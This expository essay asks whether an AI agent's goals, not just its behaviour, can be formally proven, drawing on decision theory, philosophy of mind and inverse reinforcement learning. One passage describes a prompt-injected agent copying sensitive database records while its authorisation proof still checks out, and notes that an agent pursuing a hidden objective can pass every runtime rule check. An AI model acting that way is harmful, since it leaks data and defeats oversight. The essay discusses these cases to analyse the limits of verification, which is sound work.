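# Whether an agent's goals, as opposed to its behaviour, can be formally proven

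## What would it mean to prove an agent's goal?

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is a simple agent, and an AI system that books flights or writes and runs code is a more complex one. People explain such systems by their goals (the chess program is trying to checkmate, the booking system was trying to find a cheap seat), and these explanations often predict behaviour well. It is harder to say whether anyone could prove such an explanation as a mathematician proves a theorem. The question lies between mathematical logic and the philosophy of mind, and it has no agreed answer, partly because "goal" has no agreed definition.

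Suppose two AI systems, one managing a fleet of lorries and the other a chain of warehouses, are considering pooling these assets. Each can show the other its code or its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training has set), and each needs to know the other's goal. A list of promised actions covers only the situations that somebody thought of when writing it. A partner that knows the other's goal also knows what to expect in all other situations. This matters more as the partners hand over more. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) imagined two AIs that transfer everything they own to a newly built third AI, after both verify that it will pursue a weighted average of their goals.

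Human negotiators cannot open their minds to inspection. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, that they rely instead on tone of voice, facial expression, contracts and audits. Programs can show each other their source code. Game theorists have designed programs that read each other's code and then cooperate in a one-off game where players without that access would do better to defect. One such program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but that proof covers only the opponent's behaviour, not its reasons for cooperating.

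*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) criticises the AI safety literature for not always separating an agent's intentions from its actions, or either of them from the consequences. Levine uses the example of a delivery drone to separate the three. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But even a drone whose goal is to deliver pizza may have a map that mislabels a highway as the customer's address, and then it will set the pizza down in traffic. A proof that the drone is trying to deliver pizza would not rule this out. A proof that it never lands on a road would, but it would not establish what the drone is trying to do.

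### Policies, utilities and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of what the agent has observed and done. Levine writes it π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. A policy covers situations that never come up as well as those that do, so it contains far more than any record of past behaviour.

The standard account in economics and game theory represents an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When it is unsure of the outcome, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities come from the agent's world model, its representation of its surroundings and of what its actions lead to. As the drone with the bad map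 shows, predicting an agent's actions requires knowing what it believes they will do, as well as its utility function.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, they are the preferences of something that maximises the expected value of a utility function u. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences never run in a circle, that they do not flip abruptly when the probabilities change a little, and that mixing both gambles in the same proportion with a third leaves the preference between them unchanged. But the function a·u + b, with a any positive number and b any number, describes the same preferences equally well. An agent's utility function can therefore be proven only up to a choice of scale and zero point, which is a harmless ambiguity, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

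A reward function defines a utility function by assigning a number to each state or action, and the utility is the sum of these numbers over time. Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

### The planner and the table

One example is an agent that lives in three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each step it can stay or move one room left or right, except that it can't move left from A or right from C. Its only input is the room it is in.

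One program for this agent, the planner, stores a reward for each room: 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Each step gives the reward of the room in which it ends. The planner also stores a small world model of where each action leads, such as "right" leading from A to B. It uses the rewards and the model to compute the action with the highest total reward, discounting future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Staying in C forever gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving right from B gives an immediate reward of 1 and leaves the agent in C, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Moving right from A gives no immediate reward and leaves the agent in B, so the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other totals are calculated in the same way, assuming that the agent acts as well as it can after the first step.

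| Room | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not possible | 8.1 | 9 |
| B | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 10 | not possible |

The planner picks the largest number in each row, so it goes right in A, goes right in B and stays in C. The other program, the table, stores only those three answers, with no rewards or map, and looks up the one for the current room.

Feed the two programs any sequence of rooms and they return the same actions. Do both have the goal of being in C?

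Shah's blog post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raised an earlier version of this puzzle with two tic-tac-toe players. One computes the best move from the position and the rules using minimax, which looks ahead assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up every position in a giant table. They play identically, but only the minimax player seems to be trying to win. According to Shah, this is because we attribute goals to predict what something will do in new circumstances. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the lookup player loses to almost anyone.

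The difference is harder to show in the three-room example. Shah's minimax player takes the rules as an input, so the two players can act differently when the rules change, and strictly speaking their policies were never the same. The planner has no such input. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that the command "right" now moves the agent left. The planner's world model is now false and nothing corrects it, so if it starts in A it issues "right" forever and never leaves the room, just as the table does. The difference shows only when somebody edits the programs. If they swap the two directions in the planner's world model, it heads for C again under the new wiring. If they move the 1 from C to A, it heads for A. To change the table, they have to work out the new answers first and then write them in.

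Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had this sort of advantage in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A partner can ignore the difference between the programs if it will only ever deal with the agent in these three rooms, wired as they are, but the difference matters a good deal if it plans to move the agent into another building and give it a new map.

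### Proving something about a program

A formal proof is a derivation from stated assumptions in which a machine can check every step. The specification is the precise statement that the proof shows a program to satisfy. One specification for the three rooms is that wherever the agent starts, it reaches C within two steps and never leaves. Assuming the wiring is sound, this can be proven for both the table and the planner. The proof for the table has three cases. From C the agent stays in C, from B it moves to C, and from A it moves to B and then to C. The proof for the planner first uses the arithmetic above to show that the program returns the same three answers as the table, and then goes through the same three cases.

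This specification states a behavioural property, which logicians also call semantic or extensional. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) in effect defines a property as behavioural if, whenever two programs compute the same function (give the same outputs for the same inputs), either both have the property or neither does. A structural (or intensional) property concerns how a program is written or how it computes, so two programs with identical behaviour may differ in it. Examples are "contains the number 0.9" and "compares several actions before choosing one".

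A specification for the goal of being in C could require that the agent's actions be the best ones for the rewards 0, 0 and 1 with a discount of 0.9. This is a behavioural property, and the grid of totals proves that both the planner and the table have it. The specification could instead require that the program store those rewards and compute its actions from them by comparing the alternatives. This is a structural property, and only the planner has it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a similar definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he said that a system is an optimizer if it internally carries out some sort of search according to some objective.

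It is easy to prove that the planner meets both requirements, but the table meets only one. We can't settle by proof which requirement is the right definition of "has the goal of being in C".

### Three requirements

Proving an agent's goal therefore requires a definition of what it means to have the goal, a statement of the goal precise enough to prove, and a proof that someone can find and the partner can check.

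Levine lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things mathematicians have yet to supply. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, sort existing attempts to detect goals into behavioural and mechanistic ones, find trouble with both, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, "this agent has goal G" is always a goal ascription, a claim that an interpreter makes, and a proof could show at most that the agent fits the interpretation. Proving a goal therefore requires saying what makes it true that an agent has one: its conduct, its inner workings, or the convenience of whoever describes it. Even an agent's whole policy, everything it would ever do, may not settle which goal it has. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to recover a reward function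 from observed behaviour, and began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Even if people agree on what having a goal consists in, they must still state the goal precisely. A loose statement of a tennis player's goal could cover wanting to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in under an hour. Theorists also disagree about what form the statement should take. In active inference, an approach from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. For example, a creature that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine shows how to translate such a distribution into a utility function by taking logarithms and adding them up. The translation is incomplete because an active-inference agent also values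 information for its own sake.

A proof can be flawless even if the statement it proves is poorly chosen. Levine describes a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. The danger is greater with goals, because the statement uses the agent's own terms. We then have to ask whether a goal stated in those terms describes anything in the world, and whether a goal shown in some situations holds in all of them.

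Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may be slow, or impossible in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no single procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program, and this result, Rice's theorem, is the usual reason for pessimism. Whether it rules out a proof for one particular agent is a separate question. Finding a goal in existing code or weights is also a separate problem, since the goal may not be written there as plainly as the planner's three numbers. Designers might avoid that search by building the agent so that its goal is provable from the start.

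The partner also needs attestation, which is evidence that the machine is running a given piece of code and no other. Techniques for this exist, but it is easy to overestimate what they prove. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked by prompt injection, planting instructions in the text that the agent reads. The agent copies sensitive records out of a database, while a sound zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else, shows that it had valid authorisation to use that database. Checks on conduct while the agent runs are also insufficient, because an agent that obeys every rule in pursuit of some other objective will pass them all.

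That gap may be tolerable for some deals. A partner that wants one shipment delivered can perhaps rely on proofs of behaviour alone, but a partner that is about to merge and can't withdraw afterwards seems to need more.

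## What makes it true that an agent has a goal?

The planner and the table do the same things in the same rooms, but only the planner stores a reward for being in C. Whether they share a goal depends on what makes it true that an agent has a goal. Philosophers have given four main answers, mostly with people and animals in mind. The claim that an agent has a goal might be true because it predicts the agent's behaviour well, because of what the agent would do in other circumstances, because of a state inside the agent, or because of how the agent came to be the way it is. These answers differ in what a proof has to establish and what evidence it has to start from.

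### Prediction and real patterns

In 1973 Donald Davidson gave the name "radical interpretation" to the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, with only behaviour as evidence. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger, including what happens in the brain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes both and adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the algorithm, the weights, the activations and the relevant facts about the surroundings.

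All these interpreters need a way to tell good interpretations from bad ones. An agent that walks into C and stays there may want to be in C, or it may want to be in A and mistake C for A. Lewis excluded most interpretations of the second kind by requiring that an interpretation make Karl broadly rational. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and his beliefs should be roughly those that his evidence supports.

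Daniel Dennett made predictive success the test of whether something has a goal. To take his intentional stance towards a thing, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as writing that we can decide pragmatically whether something is an intentional system, "without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". A chess computer qualifies, but so does a thermostat, which is a more awkward result.

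One objection to this view is that it leaves no fact to prove. If "the agent wants to be in C" is true only because somebody finds it useful to say, a proof of it would really be about that person. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a pattern can be real even if it is visible only to those who take a certain stance. His example is a picture of black and white bars with some dots flipped at random. One can transmit the picture dot by dot, or transmit "alternating bars" with a list of exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern in the picture, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

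In the rooms example, the agent has two possible moves in A, three in B and two in C, so it could follow any of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 fixed rules. There are only three goals of the form "be in this room", and each picks out one rule, so naming the goal is a slightly shorter way of naming the rule. With a hundred rooms in a row, there would be a hundred such goals and about 2 × 10⁴⁷ rules, so naming the goal would be far shorter.

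But "go right until you can't" is just as short, and it mentions no goal. Ascribing a goal has an advantage over mechanical rules like this only where reaching the outcome takes different moves in different places, as it would in a building with corners and locked doors. Jonathan Bennett proposed making this a requirement in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. On his proposal, we may ascribe thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude thermostats, and probably both of the programs in the three rooms.

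The interpretive account therefore leaves something to prove. Once the parties agree on a language for descriptions and a penalty for errors, they could try to prove that a certain goal, together with certain beliefs, reproduces the agent's policy more briefly than the alternatives do. The policy is the evidence, and the code matters only as a way to work out the policy. The planner and the table, which have the same policy, must therefore get the same result. Several researchers have built formal versions of the intentional stance in this way. Such a proof couldn't show that the winning ascription is the only correct one. Dennett allowed that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same data, with one accepting more errors in exchange for a simpler story. If two interpretations did equally well, he thought no deeper fact would decide between them.

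Robert Nozick objected that a sufficiently clever being could predict people's behaviour from physics alone, so it would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to them. As *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts, Dennett answered that even an extraterrestrial able to compute all the local physical causes would be missing something real. It could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she phones in an order without seeing that countless other movements, on another phone or in an email, would have placed the same order.

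Realists about goals can grant this and still disagree, because they take a goal to be a cause of the pattern, not the pattern itself. Their favourite example is Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it as a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. The conversation is full of patterns, but it is hard to believe that the machine wants to tell you anything. An interpretivist can reply that no such database would fit in the universe, so anything that really talks like this must be doing something cleverer inside. That may be right about conversation, but it doesn't help with the three rooms, where the database does exist because it needs only three entries.

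### What the agent would do

The dispositional account does not require an interpreter. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it or predicts what it would do. Similarly, an agent has an outcome as its goal if it would act to bring about that outcome in a wide range of situations, changing its means when the usual ones fail.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turns this into a test. A language model counts as intending a helpful outcome if it picks a helpful option in one context and switches to another helpful option when the context changes. A model that has only learned to favour one answer should fail, since it will keep giving that answer when it no longer helps.

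On this account, proving that an agent has a goal requires listing the situations, stating the outcome, and showing that the agent's policy leads to that outcome in each situation. For the three rooms, this means showing in each of the three cases that the agent reaches C and stays there. Trials can support the claim for a language model, but they can't prove it, because nobody can test every text the model might receive. To prove it, someone would have to reason from the model's weights to its whole policy.

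Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the situations. If they are the rooms as wired, the planner and the table have the same dispositions and so the same goal. If they include the building where an electrician has crossed the wires, both programs fail, and neither seems to have the goal of being in C. That is too strict a test for the planner, which fails because its world model is false. Chalmers states a principle that avoids this result, roughly that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The planner satisfies this even in the miswired building. The table has no world model to be false, so we would again need an interpreter to ascribe beliefs to it from its behaviour before we could apply the principle.

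The two programs would differ in their dispositions if we also counted edits to their code as situations. But an agent doesn't encounter an edit to its own code the way it encounters a locked door, and someone who counts such edits is already asking how the agent works inside.

A fault in the planner causes a different problem. Suppose a bug makes the planner choose the second-largest total in each row of its calculations instead of the largest. The agent then stays put in A and B, and if it starts in C, it moves left and never returns. Going by its dispositions, this agent avoids C. Its programmer would say it is supposed to go to C and is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about organs. If a thing's function is just some of what it is disposed to do, it can't have a function it is unable to perform. Yet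 biologists say a damaged pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it secretes none.

### Goals inside the agent

On the representational account, a goal is an inner state that represents an outcome and drives action towards it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives a general account of beliefs, desires and intentions as states that carry information, have content, can cause behaviour and play a certain role in the system.

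The planner has the goal of being in room C because it stores a 1 against that room, and moving the 1 to room A sends the agent to A. The table only behaves as if it had that goal. Each of its entries governs only what the agent does in one room, so nothing in the table sets the agent's destination as the 1 does in the planner.

A proof would have to identify the state, show what it represents, and show that it works as a goal. Even the whole policy is not enough evidence, since the table has the same policy. The prover needs the code or the weights and an account of how they produce the action. This is easier for the planner than for a neural network, because the prover can point to the line in the planner's code that compares the totals and picks the largest.

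It is hard to show what the state represents. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. Under the information condition, the thing represented must reliably cause the state, as a cat in view causes activity in a cat detector. Under the use condition, the state must guide behaviour in ways that suit the thing represented. A goal usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet, which can't have caused the present state. The content of a goal must therefore depend largely on use, and Chalmers warns that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate.

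An agent can also represent an outcome without wanting it. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a language model continuing a story in which Linda asks for a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to represent David's desire for the job, but that doesn't mean the model wants the job. Chalmers similarly points out that a system might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about, which call for very different responses. Finding the concept "war" in the system's activations isn't enough to distinguish the two.

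Dennett raised an older objection to looking for goals inside an agent. In his example, a rival designer complained that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was true and useful, although nothing in the program represented that aim. The tendency came from many other parts working together. If such cases are common, a partner who has checked every goal stored in a system may still encounter aims that aren't stored there. Defenders of the representational account can deny that these aims are goals, but the partner will still have to deal with them.

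### Selection, training and Swampman

The historical account deals best with the buggy planner. On this account, a goal is what selection, learning or design put a mechanism there to do. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection kept them only because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theory of this sort in the 1980s, treated a desire as a state whose function is to help bring about what it represents. A desire keeps that function even when it fails to perform it.

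Millikan also separated the producer of a representation from its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. David Papineau explains the distinction in *Teleosemantics* (2016) with monkeys' alarm calls. A call's meaning depends on how listeners respond to it and on the circumstances in which that response would help them survive. The planner's stored rewards also have a consumer, the routine that compares actions. On this view, the rewards' meaning depends on what that routine is for.

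On the historical account, whether a table has a goal depends on how it came about. Suppose an engineer makes tables at random, tries each one in the rooms, and keeps only those that bring the agent to C. Our table survives because it brings the agent to C, so this is its function. Suppose a second engineer gets the same table by rolling a twelve-sided die to choose among the twelve possible tables. This copy wasn't selected for anything, so it has no goal. Neither does a planner whose rewards were chosen by rolling a die. On this account, then, a table can have a goal while a planner lacks one, which is the opposite of the representational verdict.

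Two neural networks can likewise have identical weights but different goals, or one may have a goal and the other none. If that is right, studying the weights alone could not establish whether a network has a goal or what it is. A proof would also need premises about the network's past. A developer who has kept the data, training code and random seeds might let a partner rerun the training and check that it produces the same weights. A match across billions of weights would be very unlikely to be chance, but it is evidence that certain events took place, not proof. The partner also has to trust that the records describe the whole of the training.

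Even perfect records might not settle what an agent's goal is. Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which align them with the earth's field and so steer them down to the oxygen-free sediment that suits them. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to find oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to follow the local magnetic field, and the bacteria's ancestors survived by doing both. Similarly, in the first engineer's trials, C was also the room at the right-hand end. The trials selected for reaching C and for reaching the right-hand end at once, so we can't tell from the records which one is the goal.

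Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, from a 1980s lecture, tests whether history should count. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by chance, rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognises anyone or has any thoughts, because it lacks the causal history that would connect its words and states with things in the world. Although he started with the interpretation of behaviour, he thought that interpretation depends on what has caused a speaker's words.

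On Dennett's test, Swampman wants to get home, because assuming so predicts where he will go. He also has all of Davidson's dispositions. Whether he passes the representational test depends on whether an inner state needs a history to have content. Millikan accepted that a creature which came about by accident would have no beliefs or intentions. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that such theories are controversial because they make content depend on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their defenders usually reply that they are trying to find the real nature of these states. Being able to recognise a desire may not make us experts on what a desire is, just as being able to recognise water doesn't make us experts on what water is.

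That answer might satisfy a biologist, but I doubt it would satisfy a partner in a deal. Swampman will behave as Davidson would, so anyone who ascribes Davidson's goals to him will predict his behaviour correctly. Learning that a system had no goals in Millikan's sense would not make the partner any safer. Training records can still be good evidence of a system's dispositions or inner states, even if its history isn't what makes it true that the system has a goal.

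### Language models

Recent arguments about whether language models want anything draw on all four accounts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that these models are like photocopiers, passing on meaning that people put into the training text. But a model can make a picture out of keyboard characters and invent names for the picture's parts. Naming a new thing seems to take an intention to refer to it, and no earlier text can have supplied that intention. They respond with an interpretive account, on which a model has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them gives the most tractable explanation of what it does.

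In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner report that the two find strong evidence for internal representations but think it debatable whether these amount to beliefs that combine with desires to produce action, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the question. Patrick Butlin, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, sets a stricter standard for desires, requiring a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have learned a coherent set of them. Most agents built on language models don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. On Butlin's view, a system could therefore pursue an outcome competently without desiring it.

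Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, then adjust it according to which of its answers people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the later stage can give the model's inner states functions that concern the world beyond text, because it selects for qualities such as factual accuracy. If so, a model's function can change over its training history, much as penguins' wings lost the function of flight.

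Chalmers wants to develop "thought logging", in which a second system would take the facts about an AI's algorithm as input and list the AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, he uses "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. Current techniques for interpreting neural networks are better suited to beliefs than to goals, and he expects thought logging to take decades to develop.

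Chalmers's argument that thought logging is possible has the form of a proof with two premises: a complete theory of the conditions under which a system has a given belief or goal, and complete knowledge of the system's algorithm and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The system's goals would follow from the two together. A machine could perhaps check the derivation, but nobody has the first premise, and Chalmers says that a complete theory may not be possible, though partial ones probably are. The second premise includes the surroundings because, as Hilary Putnam famously argued, what a word refers to can depend on them. On a planet where a different but similar-looking liquid fills the seas, "water" refers to that liquid, even when the speaker's inner state exactly matches ours. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which doesn't depend on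 the chemistry, is often enough for interpreters.

It can also be unclear which thing has the goal. Dung and Thormann (2026), who study role-play explanations of deception by language models, leave open whether mental states belong to an instance of the model, a thread or something related, and cite work on this question by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, among others. One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, bargaining for the buyer in one and for the seller in another. A partner given a proof that "the model" wants a fair price would need to ask whether it concerns the weights or the negotiator they are running today.

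## Does everything an agent would do settle what its goal is?

An agent's history and inner workings are often hidden, so it would be convenient if behaviour were enough to settle what its goal is. Real observers see only a sample of behaviour, but suppose one of them knew the whole policy. For the agent in the three rooms, the observer would know that it goes right from A and B and stays in C. Suppose the observer also knows the layout of the rooms and the agent's discount factor of 0.9, so that only the rewards are unknown.

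### One policy, many rewards

The planner's rewards for A, B and C are (0, 0, 1). Replacing them with (0, 0, 10) only changes the scale, but replacing them with (0, 1, 2) also rewards the agent for being in B. Staying in B forever would still give a total of only 10, while moving on to C gives 20, so the agent's only best policy is the same as the planner's.

To find all the rewards that fit, let a, b and c be the rewards for A, B and C. The policy earns 10c from B or C, and b + 9c from A. If the agent waits one step in B before following the policy, it earns b + 9c, which is less than 10c exactly when b < c. If it waits one step in A, it earns a + 0.9 × (b + 9c), which is less than b + 9c exactly when a < 0.1b + 0.9c. The other possible departures from the policy, moving left from B or from C, add no further conditions. The policy is therefore uniquely best exactly when b < c and a < 0.1b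 + 0.9c.

Together, these inequalities prove that C has the highest reward of the three rooms, but they leave the values of A and B largely open. With rewards of (0, −5, 1), B is much worse than the other two rooms, and the agent crosses it only to reach C. With (0.8, 0, 1), A is nearly as good as C, but not good enough to keep the agent there.

Ng and Russell proved the general version in 2000. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

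(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. For each state, the left-hand side compares the agent's expected future reward after following its policy with its expected future reward after taking action a once instead. So the rewards that fit a policy are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities.

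R = 0 is always a solution, because if all rewards are equal then every policy is optimal, including the observed one. We can therefore never rule out from behaviour that an agent is completely indifferent. To avoid this solution, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. That is a sensible way to pick one solution, but it gives no reason to think the agent has those rewards.

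The differences between the solutions matter when circumstances change. Suppose somebody locks the door between B and C and updates each agent's world model to match, so that each agent recomputes its actions. The last agent in the following grid gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what the table lists for its current room, and 0 otherwise.

| Rewards | With the doors open | With C locked, starting in A or B |
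|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | goes to C | is indifferent between A and B |
| (0, 0, 10) | goes to C | is indifferent between A and B |
| (0, 1, 2) | goes to C | goes to B |
| (0.8, 0, 1) | goes to C | goes to A |
| 1 for obeying the table | goes to C | goes to B and tries the locked door forever |

A partner that plans to close the warehouse at C can't tell from the policy for the open building which row applies.

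### Reward shaping

Some differences between reward functions never show up in behaviour, even if the observer can lock any door. Suppose the reward R depends on the state s that the agent leaves and the state s′ in which it arrives. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and define a new reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that this change, called potential-based reward shaping, preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It does so because the added terms cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the discount turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

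For the planner, let Φ be 10 for C and 0 for A and B. Staying in C used to give a reward of 1 per step, and now gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Moving from B to C now gives 1 + 9 = 10, and moving from C back to B gives −10. The two planners make the same choices in every building, even though the original gets a reward for every step it spends in C, while the new one gets a single large reward for arriving, nothing for staying, and a penalty for leaving.

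It seems reasonable to treat the two reward functions as one goal written in two ways, even though one appears to reward arrival and the other residence. From any given starting room, the totals they give for every course of action differ by the same fixed amount, so no choice could reveal the difference. But a partner that found the second function in some code and read it literally would misunderstand the agent, so a proof about stored rewards would have to allow for the same goal being written in different ways.

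### When the agent may not be rational

So far the observer has assumed that the agent chooses the actions that best achieve its goal. The buggy planner doesn't, and someone who knew only its policy could mistake it for an agent that plans correctly and wants to stay out of C.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat both an agent's reward function R and its planning method p as unknown. A planning method turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if applying p to R gives the agent's policy. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because p could ignore R and always return the agent's policy.

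Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists usually do with competing hypotheses, doesn't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. One simple pair combines the method that ignores rewards with rewards of 0. Another combines a greedy method, which takes whichever action has the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action in the agent's policy. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits, because a short program can turn any fitting pair into either of them by applying p to R to compute the policy and then building the new pair from it.

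A pair with the opposite goal also fits. If the planner's stored 1 is changed to −1 and it chooses the smallest total in each row instead of the largest, it behaves exactly as before. In general, if (p, R) fits a policy then so does (−p, −R), where −p responds to any reward function as p would to that function's negative. Changing two signs takes very little code, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either pair. Both pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment, so watching the agent in a different one doesn't show which goal it has.

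While a reward function stays with its own planning method, its sign is bookkeeping, and a programmer could fairly say that the altered planner still aims to be in C. The sign matters in a merger, which moves the rewards from one agent to another that has its own planning method. If the partners give −R to an agent that maximises, it will stay out of C forever. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about a similar case, in which an AI system infers a person's reward function from behaviour and then maximises it. They measure harm by regret, the shortfall from the best total reward the system could have achieved. Without any assumption about the person's rationality, they can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

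Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-character code. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short. Second, they conjecture but do not prove that the pair people would endorse for a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to get the size of every such effect right.

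The conjecture seems plausible for people but not for the planner, whose rewards and method can be described about as briefly as any others that fit its policy. In the planner's case, simplicity therefore can't single out one explanation. To choose one, Armstrong and Mindermann say, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or way of planning. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake.

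### Beliefs and goals together

The observer has also been assuming that the agent's beliefs about the rooms are true. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop this assumption in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They start from a policy alone and ask in which imagined environments it would be optimal. Such an environment gives the agent a sensor reading at each step and also produces a success signal, which the agent may not see. The agent's supposed aim is to maximise the probability of at least one success. The imagined environment therefore represents both the agent's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the agent's real environment.

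Every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. For example, if the imagined environment never produces success, anything the system does is optimal. A stricter requirement is that no other policy does as well. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that the policies that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, those that involve no chance.

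To show that every deterministic policy meets it, they build an imagined environment that tests whether the agent follows that policy. At each step the environment produces a random sensor reading and, with probability 3/4, success. Once the agent departs from the policy, success becomes impossible. An agent that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs from it at the third step has had only three chances, and fails with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. Every other policy also has some probability of failing. On this reading, the agent in the three rooms believes that rooms appear at random and that a single move other than "right", "right" or "stay" in the listed places would make success impossible.

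A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely best because it is a mixture of others. If an agent tosses a coin once and then follows one of two fixed policies, its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture.

This argument can fail if the agent has limited memory, as the absent-minded driver problem shows. A motorist has to leave at the second of many identical exits but can't remember how many have gone by. A driver who always continues or always turns off never succeeds. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. Whether a policy can be uniquely optimal for some goal thus depends on which other policies the agent could have followed.

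Requiring the supposed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in doesn't exclude silly readings. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, then whatever happens next, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that success hasn't happened yet. They also show how to convert any reading into one that updates by the ordinary Bayes' rule, without changing any policy's probability of success.

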